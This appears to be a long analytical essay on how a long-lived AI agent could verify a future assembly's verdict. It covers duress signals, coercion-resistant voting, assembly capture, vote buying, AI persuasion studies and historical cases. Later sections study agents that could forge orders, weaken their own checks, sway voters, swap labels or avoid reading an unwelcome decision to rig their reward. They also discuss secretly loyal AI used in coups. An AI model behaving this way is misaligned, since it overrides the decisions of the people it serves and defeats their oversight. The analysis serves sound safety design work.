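### Forced signatures that one reader can recognise

Fraser, Garms and Quaglia (2023), in *On the Incoercibility of Digital Signatures*, give the detecting secret to a separate party, the *authenticator*. In their most secure design:

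1. When an officer creates a key, they also draw a random string, encrypt it for the authenticator and publish the result as part of their public key.
2. To sign willingly, the officer hashes the verdict together with the string and encrypts the hash for the authenticator. The officer then puts an ordinary signature on the verdict and the encrypted hash.
3. To sign under threat, the officer does the same with a false string.
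4. Anyone can check the ordinary signature, which is valid in both cases. Only the authenticator can decrypt the two encrypted parts and see whether they match.

The coercer may demand everything the officer has, including the random numbers used in the encryption. *Deniable encryption* lets the officer hand over false random numbers that make the published part of the key appear to contain the false string. The authenticator can tell that a signature was forced but can't forge signatures, because it doesn't have the officer's ordinary signing key.

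Fraser and colleagues prove that no design of this kind can work if the coercer controls how the officer creates the key. A coercer who chooses all the random numbers can run the same procedure, get the same secret key and sign without the officer. The officer therefore needs to be free from coercion when they create the key.

They also warn against using such signatures when refusing an order would reveal the signal. Their example is a forced transfer of money, where the coercer soon finds out that no money has arrived. An order to sell the reserve is very similar. If the agent doesn't sell, the coercer will know that somebody warned it, and the officers may still be in the room. A fixed delay helps here too, because if the agent waits a year before every sale, its inaction during that year doesn't reveal the warning.

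### When the coercer has a copy of the agent

A coercer who wants to recognise duress signals doesn't have to break into every copy of the agent. One forgotten backup may be enough.

| Design | Who can detect a forced verdict | What a coercer gains by reading one copy |
|---|---|---|
| Funkspiel, shared secret | The agent | Can recognise the signal and forge a clean verdict |
| Funkspiel, public-key | The agent | Can recognise the signal |
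| Monotone signatures | The officers, who later publish a stricter check | Only the checks already in use |
| Incoercible signatures | The authenticator | Nothing, unless the agent is also the authenticator |

With the public-key funkspiel design, the coercer still needs an officer to produce a clean signature. But the coercer can now check each attempt and threaten the officer again until one passes, so the officer is in more danger than with no signal.

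Protecting the copies' memory with special hardware would not solve the problem. The coercer could disconnect a stolen copy from the network, show it the signed verdict and see whether it started to arrange a sale. Any agent that can recognise a duress signal by itself will reveal through its behaviour whether the signal is present.

The agent is therefore safer if it can't tell by itself whether a verdict was signed under threat. Each copy could accept a verdict provisionally and wait for the authenticator's answer, so a stolen copy without a connection would do nothing whether or not the verdict was coerced. The authenticator would also have to answer all the copies at once, on a fixed date, because otherwise the coercer could let a stolen copy ask in advance. But this makes the authenticator a very attractive target, and the agent needs a reason to trust it.

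### Protecting the vote itself

The officers might sign willingly and truthfully that 104 members voted for the sale, even though somebody had threatened forty of them. Nobody forced the officers, so a duress signal from them won't reveal the threats, and the members need protection when they vote.

A secret ballot offers some protection against coercion, but many electronic systems give voters a receipt that lets them check their vote, and a coercer can demand to see it. Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson (2005) argue in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* that removing the receipt isn't enough, because a coercer can also order people not to vote, make them submit random ballots, or take their voting keys and vote for them.

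Their solution lets voters lie about their credentials. Each member receives a secret credential at registration, and the registrar publishes an encrypted list of the valid ones. A member under threat makes up a false credential and hands it over, or votes with it while the coercer watches, and later votes in private with the real one. The vote counters shuffle the encrypted ballots, check the credentials against the list without decrypting them, and discard ballots with false credentials. The counting work grows with the square of the number of voters, which is a problem for a country but not for an assembly of 150.

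No voting system can hide what the result itself reveals. In an example from Juels and colleagues, a coercer tells one person not to vote and knows that exactly 100 other people will. If the total is 101, the coercer knows the person disobeyed. Small assemblies are more exposed than large electorates. Suppose a coercer orders 50 of an assembly's 150 members to vote for a sale, and each of the other 100 is equally likely to vote either way. If all 50 obey, the sale will usually get between 90 and 110 votes. One disobedient member will go unnoticed, but if all 50 secretly vote against, the sale will get about 50 votes and the coercer can punish the whole group.

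The assembly could announce only whether the resolution passed, which reveals less than a count. This conflicts with publishing every member's vote by name, which would show a coercer who had obeyed. Written dissents carry a similar risk, because a coercer could tell a member to include a certain phrase and then look for it. Juels and colleagues exclude write-in votes from their system for this reason, since a coercer could make a voter write in a random string and then check the results for it.

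False credentials also make registration more important, because a coercer who is present when a member receives the real credential can take it. In *TRIP* (Merino, Colombo and colleagues, 2025), voters register in person. A machine in a privacy booth prints one real credential and as many false ones as the voter wants. The steps happen in a different order for the real one, so the voter knows which it is, but afterwards the papers look the same. In a study, 83 per cent of 150 participants created a real credential and used it to cast a mock vote. If the assembly's members did no better, about 25 of the 150 would fail to cast a valid vote, enough to change the outcome of a two-thirds vote.

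The study also tested a dishonest machine. Of the participants who used one after some security training, 47 per cent recognised and reported it. If that rate applied to the members independently, a machine that cheated ten of them would go unreported about once in 600 attempts.

Another approach is to let people vote several times and count only the last vote, as Estonia does online. A coercer can defeat this by forcing a vote at the last minute. Loki, a system published in 2024, was meant to prevent that without requiring voters to keep a secret credential. Each new ballot includes an encrypted list of the earlier ballots the voter cast freely, and a voter under threat gives the coercer a false list.

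In *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion*, Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias (2026) found that a coercer could often guess the right list, because most people vote only once. Using figures from Estonia's 2021 local elections, they calculated that a coercer with time to cast three ballots would succeed at least 80 per cent of the time. Afterwards the voter no longer knows the correct list, so can't easily replace the coercer's vote.

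They also prove a more general result, covering all the well-known designs in which the last valid ballot counts. Unless the voters and the authorities have agreed on a secret beforehand, no such system can protect voters whose only free moment may come either before or after the coercion. The coercer can vote last if a new ballot easily replaces an old one, and can otherwise vote first and lock the voter out. Qiao and colleagues repair Loki by giving each voter a random secret at registration.

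The theorem is about voting, but the officers' duress signals face a similar difficulty. If an officer and the agent share no secret, a coercer who takes the officer's key can do everything the officer could do. An officer who took office in 2078 can't have agreed on a secret with a copy of the agent that has been dormant since 2041. The design by Fraser and colleagues doesn't require such an agreement, because the officer's public key contains the secret in encrypted form and only the authenticator needs to read it. The dormant copy still has to learn which public key is the officer's, and the officer has to create that key while free from coercion.

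*Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (2026) describes a system that gives up some coercion resistance for a simple and reliable count. It argues that smartphones and postal ballots already let people prove how they voted, and that any large vote-buying operation will become public knowledge. This argument is more persuasive for a national election than for the assembly, where someone could block a sale by threatening only 51 people. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) notes that coercion can also happen entirely outside the voting system, where technical measures can do little about it.

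### The cardinals who changed their account

On 8 April 1378 sixteen cardinals, most of them French, met in Rome to elect a pope, while a crowd outside demanded a Roman or at least an Italian. They chose Bartolomeo Prignano, the Italian archbishop of Bari, who became Urban VI. Before the cardinals had announced the result, the crowd broke in, and the frightened cardinals pretended to have elected an elderly Roman colleague.

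Over the next few days the cardinals in Rome enthroned and crowned Urban, and wrote to the cardinals in Avignon that they had elected him freely. Urban then began to insult his electors and threaten their incomes. By August most of them had left Rome, and they declared the election void because they had voted in fear of their lives. In September they elected another pope, Clement VII, and Europe divided between the two.

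The crowd's threats were real, so the retraction could be true. But the cardinals had treated Urban as pope for months and withdrew their support only after they came to dislike him. They could reply that they were still in Rome, among the same people, when they crowned him and wrote the letters. The retraction was not made in neutral conditions either, since mercenaries were protecting the cardinals, who hoped for the French king's support.

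The agent would face the same puzzle if seven officers announced in June 2080 that somebody had forced them to sign in March. They might have been under threat in March, be under threat in June, or just regret the result. Any test the agent applies to the verdict has to apply to the retraction too. If a retraction needs fewer signatures than a verdict, people who dislike a freely reached verdict can force a retraction by threatening fewer officers than they would need to force a verdict.

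One solution is to let a few officers postpone a verdict, but to require as many signatures to cancel it as to issue it. The officers could also confirm the verdict a month later, each in a different country and in front of different witnesses. The cardinals' letters would have been much better evidence if they had written them after leaving Rome.

The clause should also set a deadline. Courts often refuse to cancel an agreement made under duress if the victim goes along with it for too long after the pressure ends. In an English case from 1979, a shipbuilder demanded an extra 10 per cent partway through building a tanker, and the buyers paid because they needed the ship. The judge agreed that this was duress, but the buyers lost because they waited about eight months after delivery to ask for their money back.

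### A secret veto

Only the intended receiver can detect a good duress signal, so an officer can also use a false one to block a verdict they dislike. They sign in public and secretly send the signal. An officer who refuses to sign has to do so openly and give reasons, but nobody in the assembly would know about the false signal.

When a single signal cancels the verdict, every signer has a veto. If each of ten signers has a 2 per cent chance of sending a signal by mistake or out of spite, the chance that at least one does is about 18 per cent. That is a high risk of rejecting a genuine verdict after a fifty-year wait.

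The founders could instead treat a marked signature as missing. With fifteen officers and a threshold of ten, it would then take six signals to block a verdict that all fifteen had signed, just as it takes six refusals to block one. If each officer again had a 2 per cent chance of sending a false signal, six or more would do so less than once in a million verdicts. If somebody forced all fifteen to sign and each had a 60 per cent chance of daring to send the signal, at least six would do so about 97 per cent of the time.

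This works only if each officer signs separately, because the usual combined threshold signature cannot carry individual marks. The agent should also expect all fifteen to sign. If only ten do, one signal is again enough to block the verdict, so an officer can gain a secret veto by persuading five colleagues not to sign.

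## Assemblies taken over before they decide

*Capture* is control of the designated process through its membership, rules or information, while the formal procedure stays intact. A duress signal can't reveal capture if everyone involved acts willingly. Suppose a mining company wants the reserve, and in 2079 its allies strike 60 opponents of a sale off the assembly's roll. The remaining 90 members gladly vote for the sale, and all fifteen officers willingly sign a truthful report of the vote. Their signatures are valid, but the assembly that voted is no longer the one the founders intended.

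Capture can be harder to detect than a threat, because a member who is being threatened wants the agent to know about it, but a member who owes their seat to the company doesn't.

### Removing members

If the clause requires two-thirds of the members present, 60 of those 90 votes would have been enough, so a faction with 40 per cent of the original seats could sell the reserve by keeping another 40 per cent away. If the clause requires two-thirds of all 150 seats, the sale still needs 100 votes, and the remaining 90 members can't pass it.

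A minimum attendance gives less protection than it seems to. With a minimum of 76, a faction of 51 can win by excluding 74 opponents. The founders could raise the minimum to 120, so that a sale needs at least 80 votes, but then 31 members could block any decision by staying at home. Under a rule that counts all seats, blocking takes 51 members, the same as in a full assembly, but every death or illness has the same effect as a vote against.

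The English Parliament went through such a purge in 1648. Its army had defeated King Charles I in a civil war, and Parliament was negotiating with him while the army's leaders wanted to put him on trial. On 5 December the House of Commons voted by 129 to 83 to continue the talks. The next morning Colonel Thomas Pride stood on the stairs to the chamber with a list of names, as Larminie recounts in *No deal* (2018). Lord Grey of Groby, beside him, helped to identify the members. Soldiers arrested 45 of them and turned away many more, mostly with courtesy, and others were too frightened to try to enter.

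According to UK Parliament's *Pride's Purge, 'the Rump' and regicide*, a further 86 members left in protest, and barely 200 remained. On 6 January 1649 this "Rump" passed an act to set up a court to try the king, although the House of Lords had voted against it. The king was executed on 30 January. About 470 members had been eligible to sit before the purge, so the Rump could not have passed the act under a rule requiring a majority of all seats.

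Woolrych writes in *Pride's Purge* that Henry Ireton, the officer who organised the coup, intended to close Parliament, but friendly members persuaded him to purge it instead and promised that it would soon dissolve itself. It sat until 1653, when the army threw it out. Edmund Ludlow, a colonel and member who supported the purge, later wrote that he had seen no other way to bring the king to justice "in so regular a way". Unlike a closed parliament, the purged one could still pass acts, and an agent that checked only for a valid act would have accepted one from it.

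It is also hard to establish whom Pride kept out. The army's lists are lost, and the surviving lists from the time come from writers who hated the army. *Members excluded at Pride's Purge, December 1648* (2023) gives a total of 209 imprisoned or excluded members, while the historian David Underdown had counted 231. The assembly of 2080 should therefore enter its full roll in the public log well before the vote, so that the agent doesn't depend on either side's list afterwards.

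Counting all seats doesn't help if a faction that takes over the assembly can also fill the empty ones. A faction of 60 that expels 60 opponents and appoints 60 allies has 120 of 150 votes. The clause could limit how many members may change in the two years before the verdict. A patient group could still gain ten seats a year in ordinary elections, but capture of that kind is hard to distinguish from winning.

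### Adding members

In 1712 Queen Anne's government lacked a majority in the House of Lords for peace with France, so she created twelve new lords. This was legal, and nobody had to be kept out by force. In the assembly, a faction with 60 of the 150 seats would need 120 extra seats to reach two-thirds, or 180 votes out of 270. A rule that counts all seats would not prevent this, because the new seats count too. The clause would have to state the number of seats.

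An assembly that lasts fifty years may have good reasons to add members. Britain's electorate nearly tripled in 1918, when most women over 30 and almost all men got the vote. An agent built in 1910 to treat new voters as intruders would have rejected every parliament elected from 1918 on. The founders could let the assembly enlarge itself by a slow, public procedure, with several years between the decision to admit new members and their first vote. Someone trying to take over the assembly could use the same procedure, but opponents would have time to object.

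If townspeople elect the assembly, a captor can add voters instead of members. Suppose each of the 150 seats has 1,000 voters, and the winner usually leads by 50 votes. The captor could then take 60 seats with about 3,000 invented voters, equal to 2 per cent of the electorate. John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) shows that one participant in a computer network can almost always pose as many participants unless a trusted authority vouches for identities.

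*Proof-of-personhood* schemes try to give each person exactly one credential. The World project uses a biometric method, scanning people's irises and refusing to register the same eyes twice. In 2008, Bryan Ford and Jacob Strauss proposed a lower-tech method in which people collect their credentials in person at gatherings all held at the same hour, so that no one can attend two and collect a second credential.

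These schemes limit how many credentials a person can obtain, but not who uses them afterwards. People have already sold accounts they had verified with an iris scan. A sick voter may be unable to attend a gathering. Whoever runs the scanners or the gatherings can also issue credentials to people who don't exist. So a personhood check makes it harder for outsiders to cast extra votes, but adds another body a captor could take over.

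Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) raises a stranger version of the problem. Digital minds run as software, and if their interests matter morally, some may deserve a vote. They could also reproduce by copying. If a mind and its copies doubled in number every day, there would be more than a million of them after 20 days. With one vote per mind, the result could depend on who owned the most computers.

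Iris scans would exclude all these voters, which is fair only if none of them deserves a vote. Unlike an invented townsperson, each copy may be a real individual. The assembly could make copies share their original's vote, but two copies that have led separate lives for thirty years are more like twins than one person. It could instead count only minds that existed several years before the election. That would stop last-minute copying, but not a wealthy owner who planned ahead. The founders probably can't settle this in 2030, but they can at least require the assembly to decide who may vote long before it decides what happens to the reserve.

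### Buying votes

In some existing systems, voting power is openly for sale. On Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, anyone can propose an answer once a question seems settled. If others dispute it, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on it, and those with more tokens get more votes.

In March 2025 this system had to decide whether Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with US President Donald Trump, a question on which people had bet $7 million. Malwa (2025), in *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves*, reports that the implied chance of "yes" jumped from 9 to 100 per cent between 24 and 25 March, and that the market settled on "yes" although there was no official agreement. People suspected a large token holder. Cryptonewz's *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025) identifies the wallet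 BornTooLate.eth, which held about 1.3 million tokens and had voted "yes".

This doesn't look like a profitable attack. Those tokens would have cost over $2 million, and the biggest winner on the question made about $55,000. The owner had also been collecting them for more than a year and still had them after the vote. One wallet could not easily have won alone, either. *SoK* (2025), a survey of such markets, found that the five largest wallets together controlled 45.6 per cent of the votes, and that it took the top 13 to exceed the 65 per cent needed to pass a result. But *SoK* also explains that voters have a reason to side with the majority whatever the truth is, so an early, visible vote by a large holder may persuade smaller ones to follow.

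Polymarket conceded that the result contradicted its own clarification of the question, but refused refunds because it did not consider this a "market failure". It promised clearer rules. UMA's supporters denied there had been an attack. A spokesman for the foundation behind UMA later said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that complaints came from traders who had lost money, according to Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*. Polymarket added that only 0.2 per cent of its contracts go to a vote.

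A Wall Street Journal analysis in the same article covered about a year of disputes and found that at least one voter had money on the outcome in more than 300 of them, nearly one in five. One of these voters argued that people with nothing at stake spend "five minutes max" on a dispute. The argument is self-serving, but it has some merit. Many members of the assembly of 2080 will live near the reserve or work in it, and a clause that disqualified everyone with an interest might leave only people who don't care.

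Some evidence suggests that most UMA votes are reasonable. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) asked five AI models to settle 259 disputed questions using only information from before each vote. The best model's answers matched the token holders' on 232 of them, or 89.6 per cent. Since the study treats the token holders' answer as correct, it can't show which answer was wrong in the other 27.

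A captor can also change the question instead of influencing the voters. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, examined 1,711 cases in which the creator of a Polymarket question had clarified its rules. In 83 per cent, the clarification came after the system had opened a request for an answer but before anyone had proposed one. Most of these clarifications may be helpful, but someone who could write them would not need to buy votes. The clerk who drafts the assembly's resolution has similar power. A motion "to secure the reserve's future" might include an annex that transfers the reserve to the company. The founders could write the exact question into the clause, or require the assembly to log the question's wording six months before the vote.

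The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026) reports that Polymarket has since begun testing a system that can take answers from UMA and other sources. If two independent bodies had to agree, a buyer would need to pay for both.

Nobody can buy a seat in the assembly on an exchange, but its votes may be cheaper than they look. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó showed in *Bribing Voters* (2007) that a buyer can sometimes control a committee at almost no cost. Suppose each of the 150 members would lose $10,000 if the sale went through. The buyer promises $1 to everyone who votes for it, plus $11,000 to anyone whose vote turns out to be decisive. A member can then reason as follows:

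- If fewer than 99 others vote for the sale, it fails anyway, and voting for it earns $1.
- If exactly 99 others vote for it, this member's vote decides the matter. Voting for it costs $10,000 but earns $11,001.
- If 100 or more others vote for it, it passes anyway, and voting for it earns $1.

Voting for the sale is the better choice in every case, so all 150 members do it. No single vote is then decisive, and the buyer pays $150 in total. Real members may have principles, or talk to each other and refuse together. But the example shows that an assembly can be cheap to buy even when each vote has a high price.

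The scheme fails if the buyer can't see how each member voted, which is another advantage of a secret ballot. A buyer could still promise every member $100,000 if the sale passed, but this would cost $15 million. An assembly that dissolves after its verdict is especially vulnerable to such offers, since its members will never face the voters again.

### Changing members' minds

A captor who can persuade the members doesn't need to remove or bribe them, and several recent experiments have measured how well AI systems persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared eight ways of instructing a model to argue for a political position. Telling the model to supply plenty of information worked best, moving people 2.26 percentage points further than simply telling it to persuade.

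Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well AI and people persuade in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In their main experiments, British participants rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, then rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. Relative to that group, random members of the public shifted ratings by 4.7 points, elite competitive debaters by 8.3 and AI models by about 13.9. Debaters who spent eight hours practising with the AI that had beaten them reached 9.7.

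The models' advantage seems to come from how much they say. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and length, they made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were bad at noticing false claims, which were about as persuasive as true ones.

Suppose 80 members of the assembly favour the sale and 70 oppose it, so the company needs 20 converts. In the experiments, 48 per cent of people who started out opposed ended up in favour after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the various groups of human persuaders. At those rates the company would finish with about 114 votes using AI, and between 97 and 104 using people. This comparison is rough, because members who have followed the question for years should be harder to move than paid survey participants, and opponents of the sale could use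 AI too.

The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. Two votes held six months apart, which could also serve to make a verdict final, would therefore offer some protection against a single burst of persuasion, but less against a company whose chatbots talked to members every week.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models encourage people to sign real petitions. This raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points in two experiments, with the strongest effect among people who already sympathised. The approaches that changed the most opinions were not the ones that won the most signatures. Someone trying to take over an assembly might therefore gain more by getting lukewarm supporters to turn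 up than by arguing with opponents, and the recorded speeches would not show this.

Telling members that a machine is trying to persuade them may help more on some questions than on others. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, such a warning did not detectably reduce the AI's effect, but removing facts and counterarguments from its replies did. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing persuasive intent reduced persuasion on all 60 British policy issues it tested. Perhaps people can judge evidence against a conspiracy theory whatever its source, while on a policy question they also care what the speaker wants. The sale of a reserve is closer to a policy question, so disclosure seems worth requiring.

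None of this makes the resulting vote inauthentic. Members are supposed to change their minds when they hear good arguments, and MacAskill expects AI systems to supply some of them in the long reflection. Persuasion in these studies works mostly by providing information, as a conscientious adviser would.

False information is a better reason for doubt. If members sell because they believe that pollution has already ruined the reserve, and it hasn't, they have answered the wrong question. But parliaments sometimes act on falsehoods, so a false belief alone can't void a decision. It matters more whether anyone could have corrected the mistake. If members had access to the truth but believed the company's lies, the assembly made a bad decision, but the decision was its own. The company in effect made the decision for them if it controlled everything they could read.

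A persuader could still draft twenty true and courteous replies to a member's question and send only the one most likely to make the member favour a sale. Any of the twenty could have come from a sincere neighbour, so inspecting the message would not expose the persuader. Someone might notice over thousands of messages that the replies all favour selling, but honest advice would too if selling were the better option. To tell the two apart, the agent would need its own opinion about the reserve, which the clause was meant to make unnecessary. It can more easily check whether members had independent sources and whether both sides had comparable AI systems.

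### Control of everything around the assembly

Pride needed soldiers who were willing to turn members away. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that the need for such cooperation has long protected societies against people who want to seize power, and that AI could remove that need. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey them instead of the law. Developers could make a system secretly loyal to someone, so that it behaves normally until that person needs it. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a takeover.

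By 2080, AI systems may manage the assembly's roll, transport and minutes. If these systems were secretly loyal to the company, they might delay one opponent's train and send another a summons with the wrong date. Each absence would have an innocent explanation, and nobody would have to give a human an order they could refuse.

Such a purge could still leave a pattern. Suppose again that 80 members favour the sale and 70 oppose it. If 30 opponents stay away, the 80 supporters make up two-thirds of those present. If absences were unrelated to opinions, the chance that all 30 absent members were opponents would be less than one in 500 billion. The company can't hide the pattern by delaying its supporters in the same proportion, because then it would gain nothing. But the agent needs a reliable record of the members' earlier opinions to do this calculation, and the same AI systems may keep that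 record.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties and sharing powerful capabilities among several institutions. For the assembly, this would mean that different developers should build the system that keeps the roll and the system that checks it. The founders should not expect the agent to discover in 2080 that someone has secretly controlled a government for twenty years, since even the people who live there may not know.

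### Signs of a free assembly

The agent could look for several things that free assemblies usually have. A captor with enough time could imitate all of them.

| Sign | What the agent could check | How a patient captor could stage it |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity of the roll | Most members have served for several years, and the log explains each change | Replace a few members a year through ordinary elections |
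| Notice | The log contains the date and exact question six months ahead | Publish on time, but in bland words among thousands of other notices |
| Open debate | Members and outsiders published arguments on both sides | Invite the least convincing opponents, or write their speeches |
| Dissent | Some members voted against and gave reasons | Choose loyal members to lose the vote |
| Exit | Members can resign, go abroad and speak freely there | Send loyal members abroad to praise the decision |

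Some governments that take over an assembly make less effort to hide it. East Germany's parliament contained several parties, but until the autumn of 1989 all its votes were unanimous except one, on abortion in 1972. A government more careful to hide its control would have arranged some dissenting votes every year.

These signs are therefore more useful when they are missing. Suppose the agent starts with a 10 per cent suspicion of capture, a free assembly shows all five signs 90 per cent of the time, and a captor successfully stages all five 60 per cent of the time. Seeing all five lowers the agent's suspicion only to about 7 per cent, while finding at least one missing raises it to about 31 per cent.

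Exit is probably the hardest sign to fake, because a captor has to control people who are out of reach. Roll continuity helps against a captor who arrives late. A captor who begins in 2075 can't change a membership list whose hash the agent stored in 2041, but one who began in 2035 may have written the list.

The founders can also make it harder for a patient captor to take over the assembly. They could choose its members by lot, as ancient Athens chose its juries, from all the townspeople a few weeks before it meets. Nobody could then spend ten years winning over the right 100 members. The captor would have to influence the whole town or corrupt the register or the lottery, and outsiders can inspect a register and a lottery more easily than the loyalties of 150 politicians.

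### An agent that can always find a fault

Tests for capture are dangerous because an agent that judges whether an assembly is good enough can overrule any verdict it dislikes, even without being dishonest. If it runs 20 independent tests and a healthy assembly has a 5 per cent chance of failing each one, the assembly has a 64 per cent chance of failing at least one. An agent that looks harder for faults when it dislikes the result will therefore usually find one.

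Ludlow's memoirs show that he thought the members whom Pride excluded had been "by some temptation or other drawne off to the King", so he did not regard their votes as an obstacle. An agent that ignores members because it believes a chatbot misled them is also purging the assembly, even if it is right about the chatbot.

An agent with no tests would hand the reserve to anyone who could occupy the assembly hall for an afternoon. A reasonable compromise is for the founders to write into the clause a short list of tests that depend on counting, such as whether 100 of the 150 members voted in favour, how many members changed in the last two years, and whether the question was in the log six months before the vote. They should leave out any test of whether the members were wise or well informed. They would then have to accept that the agent will obey some assemblies that a company has gradually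 and legally filled with its supporters.

The agent could also judge the assembly before it knows what the assembly decided. The officers would first send only a hash, computed from the verdict and a long random number so that the agent couldn't find the text by trying likely wordings. The agent would apply its tests and publish the result before the officers revealed the text and the number. An agent that had followed the debate could probably guess the outcome anyway. A copy that had been inactive since 2041 would find it harder, if the evidence it needed for the tests didn't reveal the outcome.

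## Agents that influence or misread their own verdict

Hiding the outcome stops the agent from judging the assembly by its decision, but by then the agent may already have influenced that decision. It has guarded the reserve for fifty years, and the members rely on its surveys to know the land's condition. If some verdicts suit the agent better, it has a reason to use that influence.

An agent can prefer one verdict without having any opinion about the reserve. Suppose the founders reward it for carrying out whichever verdict the assembly reaches. It expects a reward of 10 for a sale, which is quick, and 1 for keeping the reserve, which means decades of work that could go wrong. With a 30 per cent chance of a sale, its expected reward is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7. If it can raise that chance to 60 per cent, its expected reward rises to 6.4.

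Offering a reward of 10 for success under either verdict wouldn't remove the temptation. If the agent is 99 per cent likely to succeed at selling and 60 per cent likely to succeed at keeping, it expects 9.9 from a verdict to sell and 6 from a verdict to keep.

### Obeying a message or obeying a decision

The founders could write "carry out the first order that passes your checks" or "carry out what the assembly resolves". Both instructions lead to the same behaviour as long as every message that passes the checks is genuine, but the first refers to a signal the agent receives, while the second refers to the verdict itself.

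An agent with the first instruction can satisfy it by producing a suitable message. If it shares a secret with the officers, it can compute the tag itself. Otherwise it could steal some of the officers' shares or weaken its own checks. It would know that the assembly had made no such decision, but the instruction doesn't require one.

An agent with the second instruction gains nothing by forging an order, because it knows the forgery isn't evidence of what the members decided. It also has a reason to keep its checks strong and to look for amendments it may have missed. But it can still gain by influencing the members before they vote.

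*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with an envelope. If people tell an agent to pursue the goal that somebody put in the envelope an hour ago, the agent can learn the goal but not change it. If the goal is whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own. If the goal is whatever the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, the agent can still put a note inside, but that note is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

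The assembly's decision is not made until the vote. After that it is a fact about the past, so an agent aiming at the decision itself can no longer change it, but an agent aiming at a message about the decision can still interfere until the message arrives.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues study agents that act while still learning their *reward function*, the rule for scoring how good each outcome is. In their main example, a child can ask either parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the first answer determines the child's career. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1.

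The paper defines two properties that such a learning process may have:

- It is *unriggable* if the agent's choices don't change the reward function it should expect to end up with. After a complete history *h* of actions and observations, the process gives each reward function *R* a probability P(*R* | *h*). The average reward function is then e(*h*) = Σ P(*R* | *h*) × *R*. The process is unriggable if, at every stage, the expected value of e(*h*) is the same for every way of choosing actions. Otherwise it is *riggable*.
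- It is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on what the environment is like. Formally, P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | *μ*) × P(*μ* | *h*), where the sum runs over the possible environments *μ*. The agent's actions can help it find out which environment it is in, but they can't change which reward function is right there.

With only two possible reward functions, a process is unriggable if the agent's actions don't change the chance of either answer. The child's beliefs about the parents determine which properties the process has.

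| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |
| Each parent's answer is like a separate coin toss | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |

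In the riggable case, the child asks the mother and gets 10 instead of 1. The child still asks her if doing so carries a penalty of 1, and ends up with 9. Asking the father would have been better by both the banker's and the doctor's standards, since it avoids the penalty, but it would have left the child with the doctor's standard.

If the parents' answers are like separate coin tosses, the child can't improve the odds by choosing which parent to ask. But if the parents happen to disagree, that choice still determines the answer, so the answer isn't a fact that existed before the child chose.

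This kind of influence can do harm even when the odds stay the same. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent earns a reward if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it earns the reward if its side loses. The agent still has a 50 per cent chance of being rewarded for a white win and a 50 per cent chance of being rewarded for a black win, so the process is unriggable, but it now only has to play badly to earn the reward.

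Suppose a fire at the reserve is equally likely to burn the east half or the west half, and the assembly will order the agent to restore whichever half burned. If the agent swaps the names on the members' map, the order is still equally likely to name either half, but it always sends the agent to the half that needs no work. A watchdog that only compared how often each order came up would not detect the swap.

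Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The reverse holds, in terms of expected reward functions, if the set of possible environments is large enough.

### Refusing to ask

The paper also tests these ideas with a simulated robot on a small grid, where each step carries a penalty of 0.1. Money lies one step to the north and a stethoscope one step to the south. The robot asks a parent by walking to that parent's square, and until it asks, it gives the two careers equal weight.

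If the robot knows that both parents will say "doctor", it learns not to ask them. By staying uncertain, it can walk straight to the money and count half of the banker's reward, which gives 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. If it asked, it could earn at most 0.9, by picking up the stethoscope. Under the "doctor" standard that either parent would have taught it, its actual score for taking the money is −0.1.

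An agent built this way could leave the assembly's message unopened because it expects an order to keep the reserve. That would be a false rejection even though the agent did not doubt that the message was genuine. The founders can remove this incentive by making the goal depend on what the assembly decided, whether or not the agent has read the decision.

In another version of the experiment, the robot's designers want it to follow the mother's advice, but the parents' answers are like separate coin tosses. The robot asks the father because he is closer. It expects a reward of 5.2 but earns 2.45 on average, since the father is wrong half the time. If two bodies claimed to be the assembly in 2080, an agent with the same flaw would consult whichever was more convenient.

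### A fixed routine as the standard

Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process can be made uninfluenceable by choosing a default behavior and using the conclusion the process would have reached if the agent had followed it. In the grid experiment, the default is to walk to the mother, so the goal becomes whatever she would say.

The reserve's founders could choose a routine as the default, such as patrolling the land and publishing one survey a year in a fixed format. This would be a better default than "if nobody had switched the agent on", because without a guard there might be no reserve left to vote on. The agent's goal would be to do what the assembly would decide if the agent had kept to this routine. As long as it does keep to it, it can follow the actual verdict without having to estimate a hypothetical one. It would gain nothing by lobbying the members, because it would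 still have to carry out the verdict they would have reached if it had kept to the routine.

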